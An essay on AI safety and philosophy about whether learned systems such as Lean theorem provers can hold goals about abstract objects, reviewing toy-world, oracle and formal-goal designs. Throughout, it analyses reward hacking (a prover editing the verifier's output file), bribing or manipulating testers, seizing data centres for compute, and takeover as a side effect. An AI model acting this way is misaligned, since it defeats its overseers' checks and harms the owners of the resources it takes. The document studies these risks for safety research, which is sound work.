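# Can a learned system have goals that refer only to abstract objects?

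## What it means for a goal to be about an abstract object

Numbers, sets and proofs are abstract objects, which means they have no location in space or time and no causes or effects. A mathematician can still want to know whether a conjecture is true, and the answer doesn't depend on anything in the physical world. Some people in AI safety hope to build systems whose goals are only about abstract objects, such as theorems or a simulated "toy world" treated as a piece of mathematics, because such systems would have no motive to interfere with the physical world.

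It is unclear how a learned system could acquire a goal about an abstract object, such as a number. Engineers make modern AI systems by training them, and training is a physical process in which abstract objects can't take part.

### A theorem prover and four things it might want

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules. Engineers use it to train AI models that write proofs. The model receives a statement in Lean's language and tries to prove it. If the proof passes Lean's check, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make similar attempts more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes several provers trained this way, including the DeepSeek-Prover series and Kimina-Prover, which started from a general language model with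 72 billion parameters.

The reward can be more detailed than pass or fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean also marks which steps are sound and where the first failure occurs, and in most settings training on those marks worked better than training on the final result alone. Either way, the model receives a record of Lean's output on some machine. That record is the training signal, the physical data or reward that training uses to adjust a system's parameters.

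Now suppose that a prover of this sort has become very good at its job and has come to want something. Here are four candidates:

- **The printout goal:** that Lean prints "accepted".
- **The approval goal:** that a human looks at the result and approves.
- **The derivation goal:** that a valid derivation of the theorem exists, meaning a finite sequence of formulas that runs from the axioms to the theorem by the permitted rules.
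- **The truth goal:** that the theorem is true of the numbers.

A goal is physical if whether it is satisfied depends on the state of the physical world, including the state of a computer, and abstract if this depends only on facts about abstract objects. The printout and approval goals are physical, while the derivation and truth goals are abstract.

On an ordinary problem, nobody could tell these four provers apart, because a correct proof achieves each one's goal. Lean prints "accepted", and the researcher who reads the log is pleased. The text spells out a derivation, so a derivation exists. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, the theorem is also true.

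A little arithmetic shows how close the match is. For a proof attempt, let *a* be 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and let *d* be 1 if its symbols form a valid derivation and 0 otherwise. Suppose that under every policy π open to the prover (a policy is a rule for choosing what to do), the chance that *a* and *d* disagree is at most ε. Then

$$|\mathbb{E}_\pi[a]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]| \le \Pr_\pi(a\neq d) \le \varepsilon,$$

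and a policy that gets as many acceptances as possible falls at most 2ε short of the best achievable rate of valid derivations. With a reliable checker ε is tiny. The phrase "every policy open to the prover" is doing a lot of work, though. Give the prover the ability to edit the file where Lean's verdict ends up, and there is a policy under which *a* is always 1 and *d* is always 0.

More ordinary cases can also satisfy one goal without satisfying another. A bug in Lean could cause it to accept an invalid proof, which would satisfy the printout goal but not the derivation goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool for proving inequalities that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Lean accepts the proof and the derivation exists, but the mathematician does not approve after noticing that the statement is weaker.

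The derivation and truth goals also differ, and this difference is mathematical. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode proofs, the claim that some number encodes a PA proof of φ can be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic, which Levine writes □φ. If PA is the system of proof, the derivation goal concerns □φ and the truth goal concerns φ. If φ is the sentence "PA is consistent" and PA is in fact consistent, then φ is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove it, so □φ is false. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" only for sentences φ that it already proves. Lean's logic is far stronger than PA, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency sentence either. A prover never earns reward on such a sentence, because there is no proof for Lean to accept.

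### Abstract objects and their physical stand-ins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001, last revised 2025) gives the standard definition that an object is abstract if it is non-spatial and causally inefficacious. Numbers and pure sets are the agreed examples. Chess is harder to classify because it seems abstract, yet somebody invented it. So is the set whose only member is Plato, which causes nothing but was arguably wherever Plato was. Philosophers have not settled on a definition that classifies every case, but the case of the prover doesn't require one, because numbers and derivations are clearly abstract.

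The word "proof" can mean either a file or an abstract sequence of symbols. The file takes up memory, and a power failure can destroy it, but the sequence stays valid even if every copy is deleted.

Some philosophers, the nominalists, deny that there are any abstract objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strategy, due to Hilary Putnam and Geoffrey Hellman, that rewrites mathematical theories as claims about what is logically possible. On that reading, the derivation goal depends on what is possible and not on what Lean printed last night, so it still differs from the printout goal even if there are no abstract objects.

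For a goal to be about derivations, something in the system has to refer to derivations. Reference is the relation between a word or mental state and the thing it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reference takes proper names as the standard example, such as "George W. Bush", which refers to a particular man. The state that the prover's designers take to be about derivations may instead be about a physical proxy, which is a physical event that usually accompanies a mathematical fact and can be mistaken for it. The obvious proxy is Lean printing "accepted".

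It is hard to make a system's goal refer to the intended thing, even when that thing is a physical object. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* illustrates this with the stock example of an AI that maximises paperclips. The AI's goal is a function of the number of paperclips in its model of the world, and nobody has a clear account of what would make that model refer to paperclips at all. A paperclip can at least reflect light into a camera, which a derivation cannot do.

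One more term belongs here. An instrumental subgoal is something a system seeks because it helps with almost any goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of an agent that sets out to save the world and spends much of its time on making money. For a prover, the natural instrumental subgoal is more computing power, which allows longer searches. So a prover that grabs processors hasn't thereby shown that it has a physical goal in the sense that matters here. It may want processors only for the sake of theorems. (Whoever owned the processors may not find this comforting.)

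### What it takes to have a goal

All this assumes that a prover can want things. Philosophers disagree about what that would involve, and two families of views matter most here.

Representationalists hold that a goal is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this view, which requires such states to have content that one can evaluate, to have causal powers, and to largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Their example is a set of simulated characters, each run by a language model together with a text file of memories and aims. One character's goal of holding a Valentine's Day party was an English sentence in its file, which anyone could open and read. The program fed that sentence into the character's planning, and the character went round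 inviting the neighbours.

A theorem prover doesn't need to keep a file like that. If it has a goal in the representationalist's sense, the goal may lie in its activations, the patterns of numbers that pass through the network as it works. Researchers look for goals there with probes, small classifiers that learn to predict some feature from the activations alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, while it moved step by step across a grid towards a goal square. The probes recovered a coarse map, including the rough positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found.

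That is decent evidence that a trained network can represent a target and act on it, but it doesn't carry over easily to the prover. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a probe which seems to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might equally be detecting "widely believed by experts", because the two labels agree on most of the data. The problem looks worse for the prover, because a probe for "this is a valid derivation" would learn from examples on which "Lean will accept this" has the same label almost every time.

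The other family of views locates a goal in the pattern of behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a formula from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which says roughly that an agent desires an outcome if it tends to do whatever would produce that outcome if its beliefs were correct. Interpretationism, a closely related position defended by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of what it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) illustrates the idea with someone buying a cup of coffee. Her cell biology could explain the purchase, but "she wanted coffee" is a vastly simpler explanation and predicts nearly as well, so according to interpretationism she did want coffee.

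The weakness of inferring goals from behaviour is that several goals can explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, a simple agent that has learned to run through mazes to a piece of yellow cheese, which wins the game, could want to win or could want to be near yellow pixels. Both goals fit everything it has done. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world, because many pairings of the two produce the same actions.

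Arghal and colleagues found a small case in which a model's behavior fits two descriptions of its goals. In some of their grids, a key opened a door on the way to the goal square, and the model picked up the key every time. In others, they left the key but removed the door. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The model's only goal may be to reach the goal square, with the key as a distraction, or it may also have a weak preference for keys.

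The natural remedy is to change the surroundings and observe the system's behaviour, for example by recolouring the cheese. For the prover, researchers could install a version of Lean with a known bug, let the prover find out about it, and see whether it submits the fallacious proof. If it does, that is evidence for the printout goal. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a prover with the approval goal would also hold back, and one with the printout goal might too if it expected its engineers to notice and retrain it.

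Interpretationism makes it fairly easy for a system to have an abstract goal. If "it seeks derivations" predicts the prover's behavior better than any rival description, then the prover seeks derivations, and no further account of how it represents them is needed. But if no situation, actual or merely possible, would separate the printout from the derivation, there may be no fact about which of them is the prover's goal. A representationalist can say that there is a fact even then, but it depends on what the prover's internal state refers to, and that requires a theory of reference that works for things without effects. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as two separate things to look for. That seems sensible for the prover too, since neither kind of evidence settles much alone.

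On a minority view, desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure. If this is right, the prover may not want anything. But a prover that schemes to get "accepted" printed causes just as much trouble if it feels nothing, so safety depends on how it steers outcomes.

### Possible, trainable, exclusive

People who argue about abstract goals often mix up three questions: whether a system can have such a goal, whether training could produce one, and whether it could be the system's only goal.

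The example of the mathematician at the start is a good argument that a goal can be about an abstract object. Humans seem to care about whether theorems are true, so caring about such things can't be incoherent. A sceptic can still object that it is odd for a fact nobody can change to motivate anything, and that it is unclear how a brain or a network could represent something that never affected it. Even if the example survives these objections, it shows very little about whether training by reward can produce such goals, because humans didn't get their interest in theorems from a few million results from the proof checker Lean. It is also no evidence that a system could have only such goals, since mathematicians want other things too, such as food and secure jobs.

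Arguments from the other side also shift to claims about what training produces. One example is "The reward is physical, so the prover must want the reward," which is a shaky claim. Levine notes that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training, and cites an essay by Alex Turner and experiments by Langosco and colleagues. This removes a reason to think the prover must end up with the printout goal, but it gives no reason to think the prover ends up with the derivation goal. Some third goal that nobody has thought of would fit the observation just as well.

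A safety design that relies on abstract goals works only if such goals are possible, training can reliably produce them, and the system has no physical goals alongside them. If abstract goals are impossible, whatever the designers build will have a physical goal or none. If they are possible but training can't reliably produce them, the designers may get a prover whose goal is a physical proxy, and its record on ordinary problems will look perfect. The third requirement is the easiest to underrate. A prover with a strong goal about derivations and a weak one about printouts can still be unsafe. Suppose two plans lead to the same proof, but one also gives the prover control of the machine that runs Lean. The plans are equally good by the derivation goal, however strong it is, so the weak goal about printouts decides between them.

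## Safety designs that depend on abstract goals

### Watching an AI in a toy world

The simplest design of this kind comes from Alex Mennen. It starts with a simulated toy world whose physics and materials are close enough to ours that a machine that works there should also work here. An AI acts inside the simulation and pursues a goal there, such as making a pump that moves water with very little energy. People watch and build a real copy of the pump. If the copy fails, they look for the difference in physics that explains the failure, correct the simulation and run it again.

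Two descriptions fit this AI. On the physical description, it is a program on a computer, trying to put the computer that runs the toy world into a certain state. On the abstract description, it is one computational process affecting another, as an early line of a long calculation affects a later one. The abstract description leaves out the machine that carries out the calculation.

Some notation, which is not Mennen's, makes the difference exact. Let *s*₀ be the starting state of the toy world, *a*ₜ the AI's action at step *t*, and *F* the rule that takes the toy world from one state to the next:

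$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t).$$

Given the AI's policy, this equation defines a final state *s*_T, which is a mathematical object. Let *m*_T be the contents of the computer's memory at the end. If the computer works properly, *m*_T is a record of *s*_T. But a program that broke into the memory and wrote in a record of an excellent pump would change *m*_T without changing *s*_T.

The AI has a reason to interfere with our world only if it fits the physical description. It might then, for example, hack into other computers to get more computing power for controlling the one it cares about. Mennen considers an AI that fits the abstract description and thinks of manipulating the people who watch it. The toy world doesn't contain those people or their computers, so the attempt would use up steps of computation and gain nothing. A competent AI would therefore drop the idea, and if our computer simulates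 that AI accurately, the physical copy will too.

This argument doesn't show that the abstract description is true of any particular program. While the computer works properly and the AI keeps to the toy world, both descriptions predict the same actions, just as the printout and derivation goals did for the theorem prover. Mennen hopes that developers can favour AIs that fit the abstract description, but gives no method for training one. Critics also doubted the argument itself. Rohin Shah asked why such an AI wouldn't want more computing power for its own thinking, and Vanessa Kosoy argued that a strong enough search would find our world anyway.

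Mennen got the idea partly from an accident with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by varying the best ones so far. The algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It tested its designs on real hardware and arrived at a radio receiver, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A computer model of the circuit would have had no such signals to pick up.

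Mennen concedes that this isolation would keep a toy-world AI from working out how to stop other people from building dangerous AI, because that requires reasoning about the real world. But it could still do engineering, including designing better AI. Mennen therefore suggests letting it design its own successors, provided that they too optimise only over toy worlds and that people inspect each one before deciding whether to run it. This would require a precise definition of "optimises only over toy worlds", which Mennen didn't have, and some safeguard against designs with other agents hidden inside them.

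### A simulation with an end time

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012), a forerunner, proposed a way for designers to see what an AI would do to the world before they built it. A learning program observes people and their surroundings for a while and produces a model of them. To learn properly, the program needs to observe the results of actions, but it isn't allowed to act, so many "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" act in its place. These agents would have to exist before the process could start. The AI under test then runs inside the model, and the designers explore the future it creates, panning and zooming as in Google Earth.

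Hibbard defined the tested agent's utility, the number it tries to make large, over histories of the simulated environment. Write *h* for such a history, *u*(*h*) for its utility and *ha* for the history followed by the action *a*. The value of a history is then

$$v(h)=u(h)+\gamma\max_{a}v(ha),\qquad 0\le\gamma<1,$$

where γ makes later utility count for less, and *v*(*ha*) is an average over what the agent might observe next. Hibbard also set *u*(*h*) to zero for every history that runs past a chosen end time. All the later terms then vanish, so two plans that differ only in what happens after the end have equal value.

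To prevent the agent from bribing its users, Hibbard gave the simulation an end time and added a rule that nobody looks at it until it has finished. The model of the world may include the fact that people have built a system for testing AIs, and the agent may infer that it is the one being tested. It could then write a message into the simulation, offering to work for the users in the real world if they alter the simulation to raise its utility. Under Hibbard's rule, users could read this offer only after the simulation had ended, when they could no longer alter it.

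Bribing users cannot change a mathematically defined state like *s*_T, so an agent that gains when people tamper with its simulation has a goal about the physical run of that simulation. Defining utility over "the simulated environment" does not specify whether the goal concerns the run or the mathematics, and Hibbard's precautions matter only if it concerns the run. Those precautions depend on timing and on the users' self-restraint. Hibbard did not claim to have settled these issues, and thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world for them.

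### "Platonic" goals

In *Platonism*, a writer who goes by quila classifies systems by their goals alone. A system is Platonic if it has no goals, or only goals about what to do in isolation, such as "in isolation from any world, (try to) output A", where A could be the true answer to a question or a proof of some conjecture. A system is not Platonic if its goal is to ensure that A ends up in the memory of the physical computer running it. If that system can't work out A, its goal gives it a reason to gather resources and power until it can, which is the danger quila wants to avoid.

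For a proof, the accepted and rejected goals correspond closely to the derivation and printout goals. But quila's list of possible As also includes the most common next symbol in some world before the system existed in it, which is roughly what a language model learns to predict. If that world is ours, the most common symbol is a fact about physical history. A Platonic goal can therefore concern physical facts, as long as they are not about a state the system is supposed to bring about. This makes Platonic goals a somewhat wider category than abstract goals.

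quila describes the category as a solution to outer alignment, the problem of finding a goal that would be safe if a system had it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to have the chosen goal. quila believed that Platonic goals were also easier to reach by training, but the argument for that was still to be written.

### An oracle with one bit of output

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle doesn't depend on what the AI's goal is. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI sends a candidate proof to a verifier. The verifier checks whether the proof is valid in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard list of axioms for mathematics. It outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed with thermite.

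If the verifier is sound, even a cunning AI can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. A hostile AI that has found a proof can only choose whether to reveal that one exists. People learn very little from a 0, since it may mean that there is no proof, that the AI didn't find one or that it chose not to send it.

Yudkowsky presents the design in a dialogue, where one speaker says it may well be safe but is useless, because knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is provable wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. The speaker, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, guesses that such a box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades but his own by only a week or a month, because most of the work in his field is thinking up the theorems. The AI could suggest theorems too, but that would give it much more room to influence how people design later AIs, and the design would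 lose the safety that came from limiting its output to a single bit.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the dialogue's own example, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people checked it in about a day. Dozens of them compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false one. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not affect them. This is very close to the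 oracle's arrangement, except that the logic is different and there was no thermite.

So far people have learned surprisingly little from the proof beyond the verifier's one bit. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there is no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians expect to extract the proof's ideas in time, which they could not do if they had only the verifier's output of 1.

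The way Alpöge and Claude found the proof also counts against the oracle. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude got far ahead of him near the end. Their collaboration required a great deal of communication in both directions, which the oracle would almost entirely prevent.

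Human guidance isn't always so important. Torres cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September, an OpenAI model settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes it as only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. The dialogue's guess that a powerful prover could advance mathematics by decades now looks reasonable.

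Its complaint, however, was about protection from dangerous AI, and little has happened in 2026 to refute that. None of these theorems makes an AI easier to control. Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI. Still, I don't think the oracle is useless in general, because a single bit is useful wherever people can already state the property they need, for instance that a piece of software never shows one user's data to another.

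These results are even weaker evidence about whether a mathematics-only system would be safe, because none of them came from one. Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about daily life. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it improved a long-standing bound on a related question. A system that had learned only mathematics might do as well, or it might do worse without that other knowledge.

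### Formulas that describe our world

Some designers want a mathematical goal for nearly the opposite reason. They want the AI to act on our world, and they don't trust ordinary words to direct it. Orthogonal, a research organisation, argues that an AI's concepts break down and change as it learns, so a goal that relies on human concepts may come to mean something else, while a formula would keep its meaning.

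*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposed what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it was an adequate solution. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would arrive at it. Christiano's process uses *H*, a mathematical model of a person that fits data from brain imaging, and *T*, a hypothetical environment in which that person has unlimited computing power. The person can create companions and think for as long as necessary. The process eventually outputs a number, *U*, and the AI's goal is to make *U* large.

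Once the brain data are in place, *U* is as fixed as the millionth digit of pi. The AI is nevertheless supposed to act in our world, because the people in the hypothetical environment can simulate the AI and let *U* depend on how it behaves. (How an agent could treat a fixed number as something it controls is a puzzle in its own right.)

In the discussion thread *formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant observes that this AI would directly care only about the hypothetical world, and might take over ours as a side effect. Another worries that it might "eat the universe" to get enough computing power to work out *U*. So a goal that refers only to a computation can still give an AI a strong motive to interfere with us.

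A further objection in the thread shows how much the AI would have to learn from the physical world. Suppose the definition of *U* contains a cryptographic hash in place of the brain data, and begins by recovering the data through brute force. A hash is a short string that is easy to compute from the data and practically impossible to reverse. *U* is the same number as before, but an AI that studied only the formula could no longer tell that torturing people is probably bad according to *U*. It would have to learn that from actual people.

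Leake and Persson, at Orthogonal, wrote out a more detailed goal called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". A real computer holds a file containing a question and, some time later, a file containing an answer. QACI concerns the answer that would have appeared if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions. The formula uses that answer as a mathematical function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI has to output an action with a high score.

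To express this without pointing at anything, the formula has to find that file among all the universes that a computer could in principle simulate. Leaving out some arguments of the functions, it is

$$\text{Score}=\text{Compose}\Big(u\mapsto\sum_{\alpha,\,\xi,\,\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_q} w(\alpha)\,K(\xi)\,\text{Loc}_{\mu_1}(\gamma_1)\,\text{Loc}_{\mu_2}(\gamma_2)\,\text{Loc}_{q}(\gamma_q)\,N(u)\Big).$$

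Here α is a possible starting state of a universe and *w*(α) is its weight. Background information, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory from the physics, is written ξ, and *K* gives simpler information more weight. The string *q* is the content of the question file. The strings μ₁ and μ₂ are large bodies of data about our world that the designers collect before and after creating that file, respectively. *N*(*u*) is the weight of the scoring function *u* among the answers, and Compose combines the scoring functions, perhaps by averaging them. The sum covers only cases where μ₂ comes later than *q*.

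The three Loc factors connect the formula to the physical world. The part of the formula before them covers every possible universe without singling out ours. Loc locates a given string in a universe by trying pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the universe into the string and everything else, and the other reassembles the state with a different string in the same place. A pair gets more weight if it is simple and fast and if the altered state shares most of its past with the original. Each γ is one such way of swapping the string.

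Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two universes, a simple one with weight 0.9 that doesn't contain the strings and a complicated one with weight 0.1 that does. Let the three Loc factors multiply to 10⁻¹² in the simple universe, where only very contrived programs can "find" the strings, and to 10⁻³ in the complicated one. Their contributions are then 9 × 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁴, so the complicated universe contributes about a hundred million times as much. With real strings, the hope is that nearly all the weight falls on our world.

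An attacker could plant copies of the strings elsewhere. Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that an agent with power over a formally specified agent's surroundings can control what the specification yields. Leake and Persson therefore have Loc favour the states closest in time, so that the attacker can't easily capture the location.

A goal written in formal terms may still not be abstract, because that depends on what determines whether the goal is satisfied. Leake and Persson suggest that μ₁ and μ₂ could be lookups that fetch data from the internet when the AI needs them. An action's score would then depend on what a server returned, so the goal would be physical even though it was written entirely in symbols.

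If the designers freeze the strings instead, Score is a fixed mathematical function. The goal "Output an action with a high Score" then literally meets the definition of abstract, and it seems to pass quila's test, with the best-scoring action as A. But it doesn't make the AI indifferent to us, because a good Score would rank actions by what they lead to in worlds that contain those strings. Orthogonal intends this, since it wants an AI that pursues its goal in the worlds "we likely inhabit". Mennen's argument therefore requires the goal to be not only abstract but also about mathematics that doesn't model our world with the AI in it.

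Most of these designs specify a goal but not how a system would acquire it. The last column of the table lists what training would have to achieve for each design.

| Design | What the goal is about | What the design is meant to prevent | What training would have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy world | The toy world as a mathematical process | Interference with our world, such as hacking for computing power | A goal about the process and none about the computer that runs it |
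| Simulated test with an end time | Histories of the simulated environment up to the end time | Manipulation of the people running the test | A goal confined to the simulation that lapses at the end time |
| Platonic system | What to output in isolation from any world, or nothing | Gathering power to secure an output the system can't work out | No goals about physical states |
| Provability oracle | Left unspecified | Influence through the system's output | Skill at finding proofs, and enough willingness to submit them |
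| Formal indirect normativity | The number that a modelled person's deliberation would produce | Terrible results from a badly specified goal | A goal about that number, and sound reasoning about it early enough to avoid doing damage |
| QACI | Scores for actions, taken from hypothetical answers in worlds that contain certain strings | A change in the goal's meaning as the AI's concepts change | Orthogonal doesn't rely on present training methods and wants a new kind of AI that takes the formula as input |

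## How a goal about unchangeable facts can guide action

The AI in Christiano's proposal has to make a fixed number large. This sounds impossible because people usually choose between actions by comparing what each would change, and no action changes a mathematical fact. Aristotle says in *The Complete Aristotle* that nobody deliberates about whether the diagonal of a square has a common measure with its side, because our efforts can't bring such things about.

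Suppose a prover's goal is that a certain theorem is true, and it gives the theorem a probability of 0.7. Its expected score is 0.7 whether it searches for a proof or prints the alphabet, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer either action. The derivation goal has the same defect when taken literally, because whether a valid derivation exists doesn't depend on anybody looking for it.

Mathematicians avoid this problem because they want to *know* whether the theorem is true, and work can change what they know. But knowing is a state of a brain or a computer, so the goal of knowing something is physical. Designers need another kind of goal if they want it to be abstract and still give a prover a reason to do mathematics.

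### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah asked why Mennen's toy-world AI wouldn't want more computing power for its own thinking. To prevent this, he said, designers would have to make the AI want the result of running itself, unmodified and with no extra computing power, on the toy world. He thought this would be very hard.

Mennen replied that if the AI tricked people into simulating a similar AI with more computing power, the similar AI would have more influence over their simulation, but the original process would have no more influence over the abstract toy world than before.

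Shah then objected that this seemed "very fatalistic" and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. Mennen answered by restating the abstract description, this time with the AI and its idealised hardware inside the mathematical toy world. Shah found this clearer, but wasn't sure which beliefs it had changed.

Mennen's first reply answers the objection about computing power well, provided that the AI's goal is about that one abstract process and not about whatever improved version people end up running. The charge of fatalism is harder to answer, because if the AI is a fixed piece of mathematics, everything it does is as fixed as the theorem.

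### Scoring a function or scoring a world

The main repair is to make the goal relate the agent's output to the mathematical fact. Let *x* be a question with a definite mathematical answer *f*(*x*), such as whether a certain large number is prime. Let π be the function that the agent's program computes, so that π(*x*) is its answer. One goal scores this function:

$$U_{\text{function}}(\pi)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi(x)=f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

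Another scores a whole world *w* by what it contains. Let *r*(*w*) be the contents of a particular register, a small storage cell in a computer, in that world:

$$U_{\text{world}}(w)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(w)=f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both goals refer to *f*(*x*), and neither requires the agent to change it. The function-scoring goal is abstract because it compares two mathematical objects, while the world-scoring goal depends on the state of a computer. This difference matters as soon as the agent could use more computing power.

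Suppose that an agent could answer now and be right with probability 0.6, or seize a data centre first and raise the probability to 0.99. (The answer itself isn't random. The probabilities measure the agent's uncertainty about mathematics.) For the world-scoring agent, the expected scores are

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{world}}\mid\text{answer now}]=0.6,\qquad \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{world}}\mid\text{seize first}]=0.99,$$

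so it seizes the data centre. It would even accept a considerable risk of failure. Say the attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and otherwise the owners switch the agent off before it can write anything in the register. Seizing is then worth 0.99*q*, which is more than 0.6 whenever *q* is above about 0.61. A plan that fails one time in three is still worth trying.

For the function-scoring agent, π(*x*) is what the program outputs when an idealised machine gives it *x*, no other input, and a budget of *N* steps. Planning to seize the data centre uses some of those steps, leaving fewer for the question. The data centre's results could reach the program only as further input, which the definition of π(*x*) excludes. The plan therefore lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to, say, 0.58, so the agent does better to answer now.

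This depends on both the fixed input and the fixed budget. If "the program's output" meant its output after any messages it receives from outside, the data centre's answer could be one of those messages, and seizing the data centre would help the agent again. Without a budget, the agent wouldn't need the data centre, because an idealised machine never runs out of steps. But it might choose a calculation that takes a billion years to raise its chances from 0.99 to 0.999. The people waiting for an answer would get nothing, and switching off the computer wouldn't matter to the agent, since π(*x*) is the same whether or not anyone runs the program to the end.

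### Choosing the output of a fixed function

The repair seems to move the puzzle to the program's own output without solving it. A deterministic program has only one possible output on *x*, so whether π(*x*) equals *f*(*x*) is also a fixed mathematical fact. In *Platonism*, quila encountered this problem and gave one wording of the Platonic goal in a footnote, "try to be the kind of program" that outputs A. Readers might ask how anything can try to be a kind of program when it is already settled which program it is.

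Causal decision theory, the standard academic account of rational choice, doesn't explain how such a goal could guide action. It evaluates an act by what the act would cause, and no physical act causes an abstract function to have one value or another. A causal decision theorist with the function-scoring goal would be as indifferent between acts as the prover that printed the alphabet.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. The paper compares an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other.

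In one of their cases, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, who reasons in exactly the same way in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting brings in an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. A functional decision theorist reasons that both choices are outputs of one function, compares only the two outcomes in which the choices match, and cooperates.

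In notation adapted from theirs, with *V* for the value of the outcome, the theories recommend

$$\text{causal: }\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[V\mid do(\text{Act}=a)],\qquad \text{functional: }\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[V\mid do(\pi(x)=a)].$$

The operator *do* sets one variable to a chosen value and updates only what depends on it. In the causal version that variable is a physical movement, and in the functional version it is the output of a function. An agent with the function-scoring goal can use the functional version. Its expected score is 0.6 if it supposes that π(*x*) is "prime" and 0.4 if it supposes "not prime", so it answers "prime".

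*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains how an agent can settle something that is already fixed. An agent knows some logical facts and can infer more, but it usually can't infer its own decision before making it. Statements about that decision are unusual because the agent makes them true or false by deciding. Other facts follow from the decision, including the fixed outputs of programs that take no input.

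Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both that box and a second one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Nesov writes the whole situation as a program with no parameters, which runs the agent and also a predictor whose code looks different from the agent's but always gives the same output. The agent proves that the program returns 1,000,000 if it takes only the closed box and 1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only the closed box. One of these two "if" statements is trivially true because its condition is false, but the agent can't tell which until it chooses.

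This largely answers Shah's charge of fatalism. It also helps that the problem isn't unique to abstract goals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so it is already unclear what other actions it "could have taken". Such a procedure could still control a robot that prefers a charged battery to an empty one, so fixed outcomes don't rule out preferences.

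### Supposing that a computation came out differently

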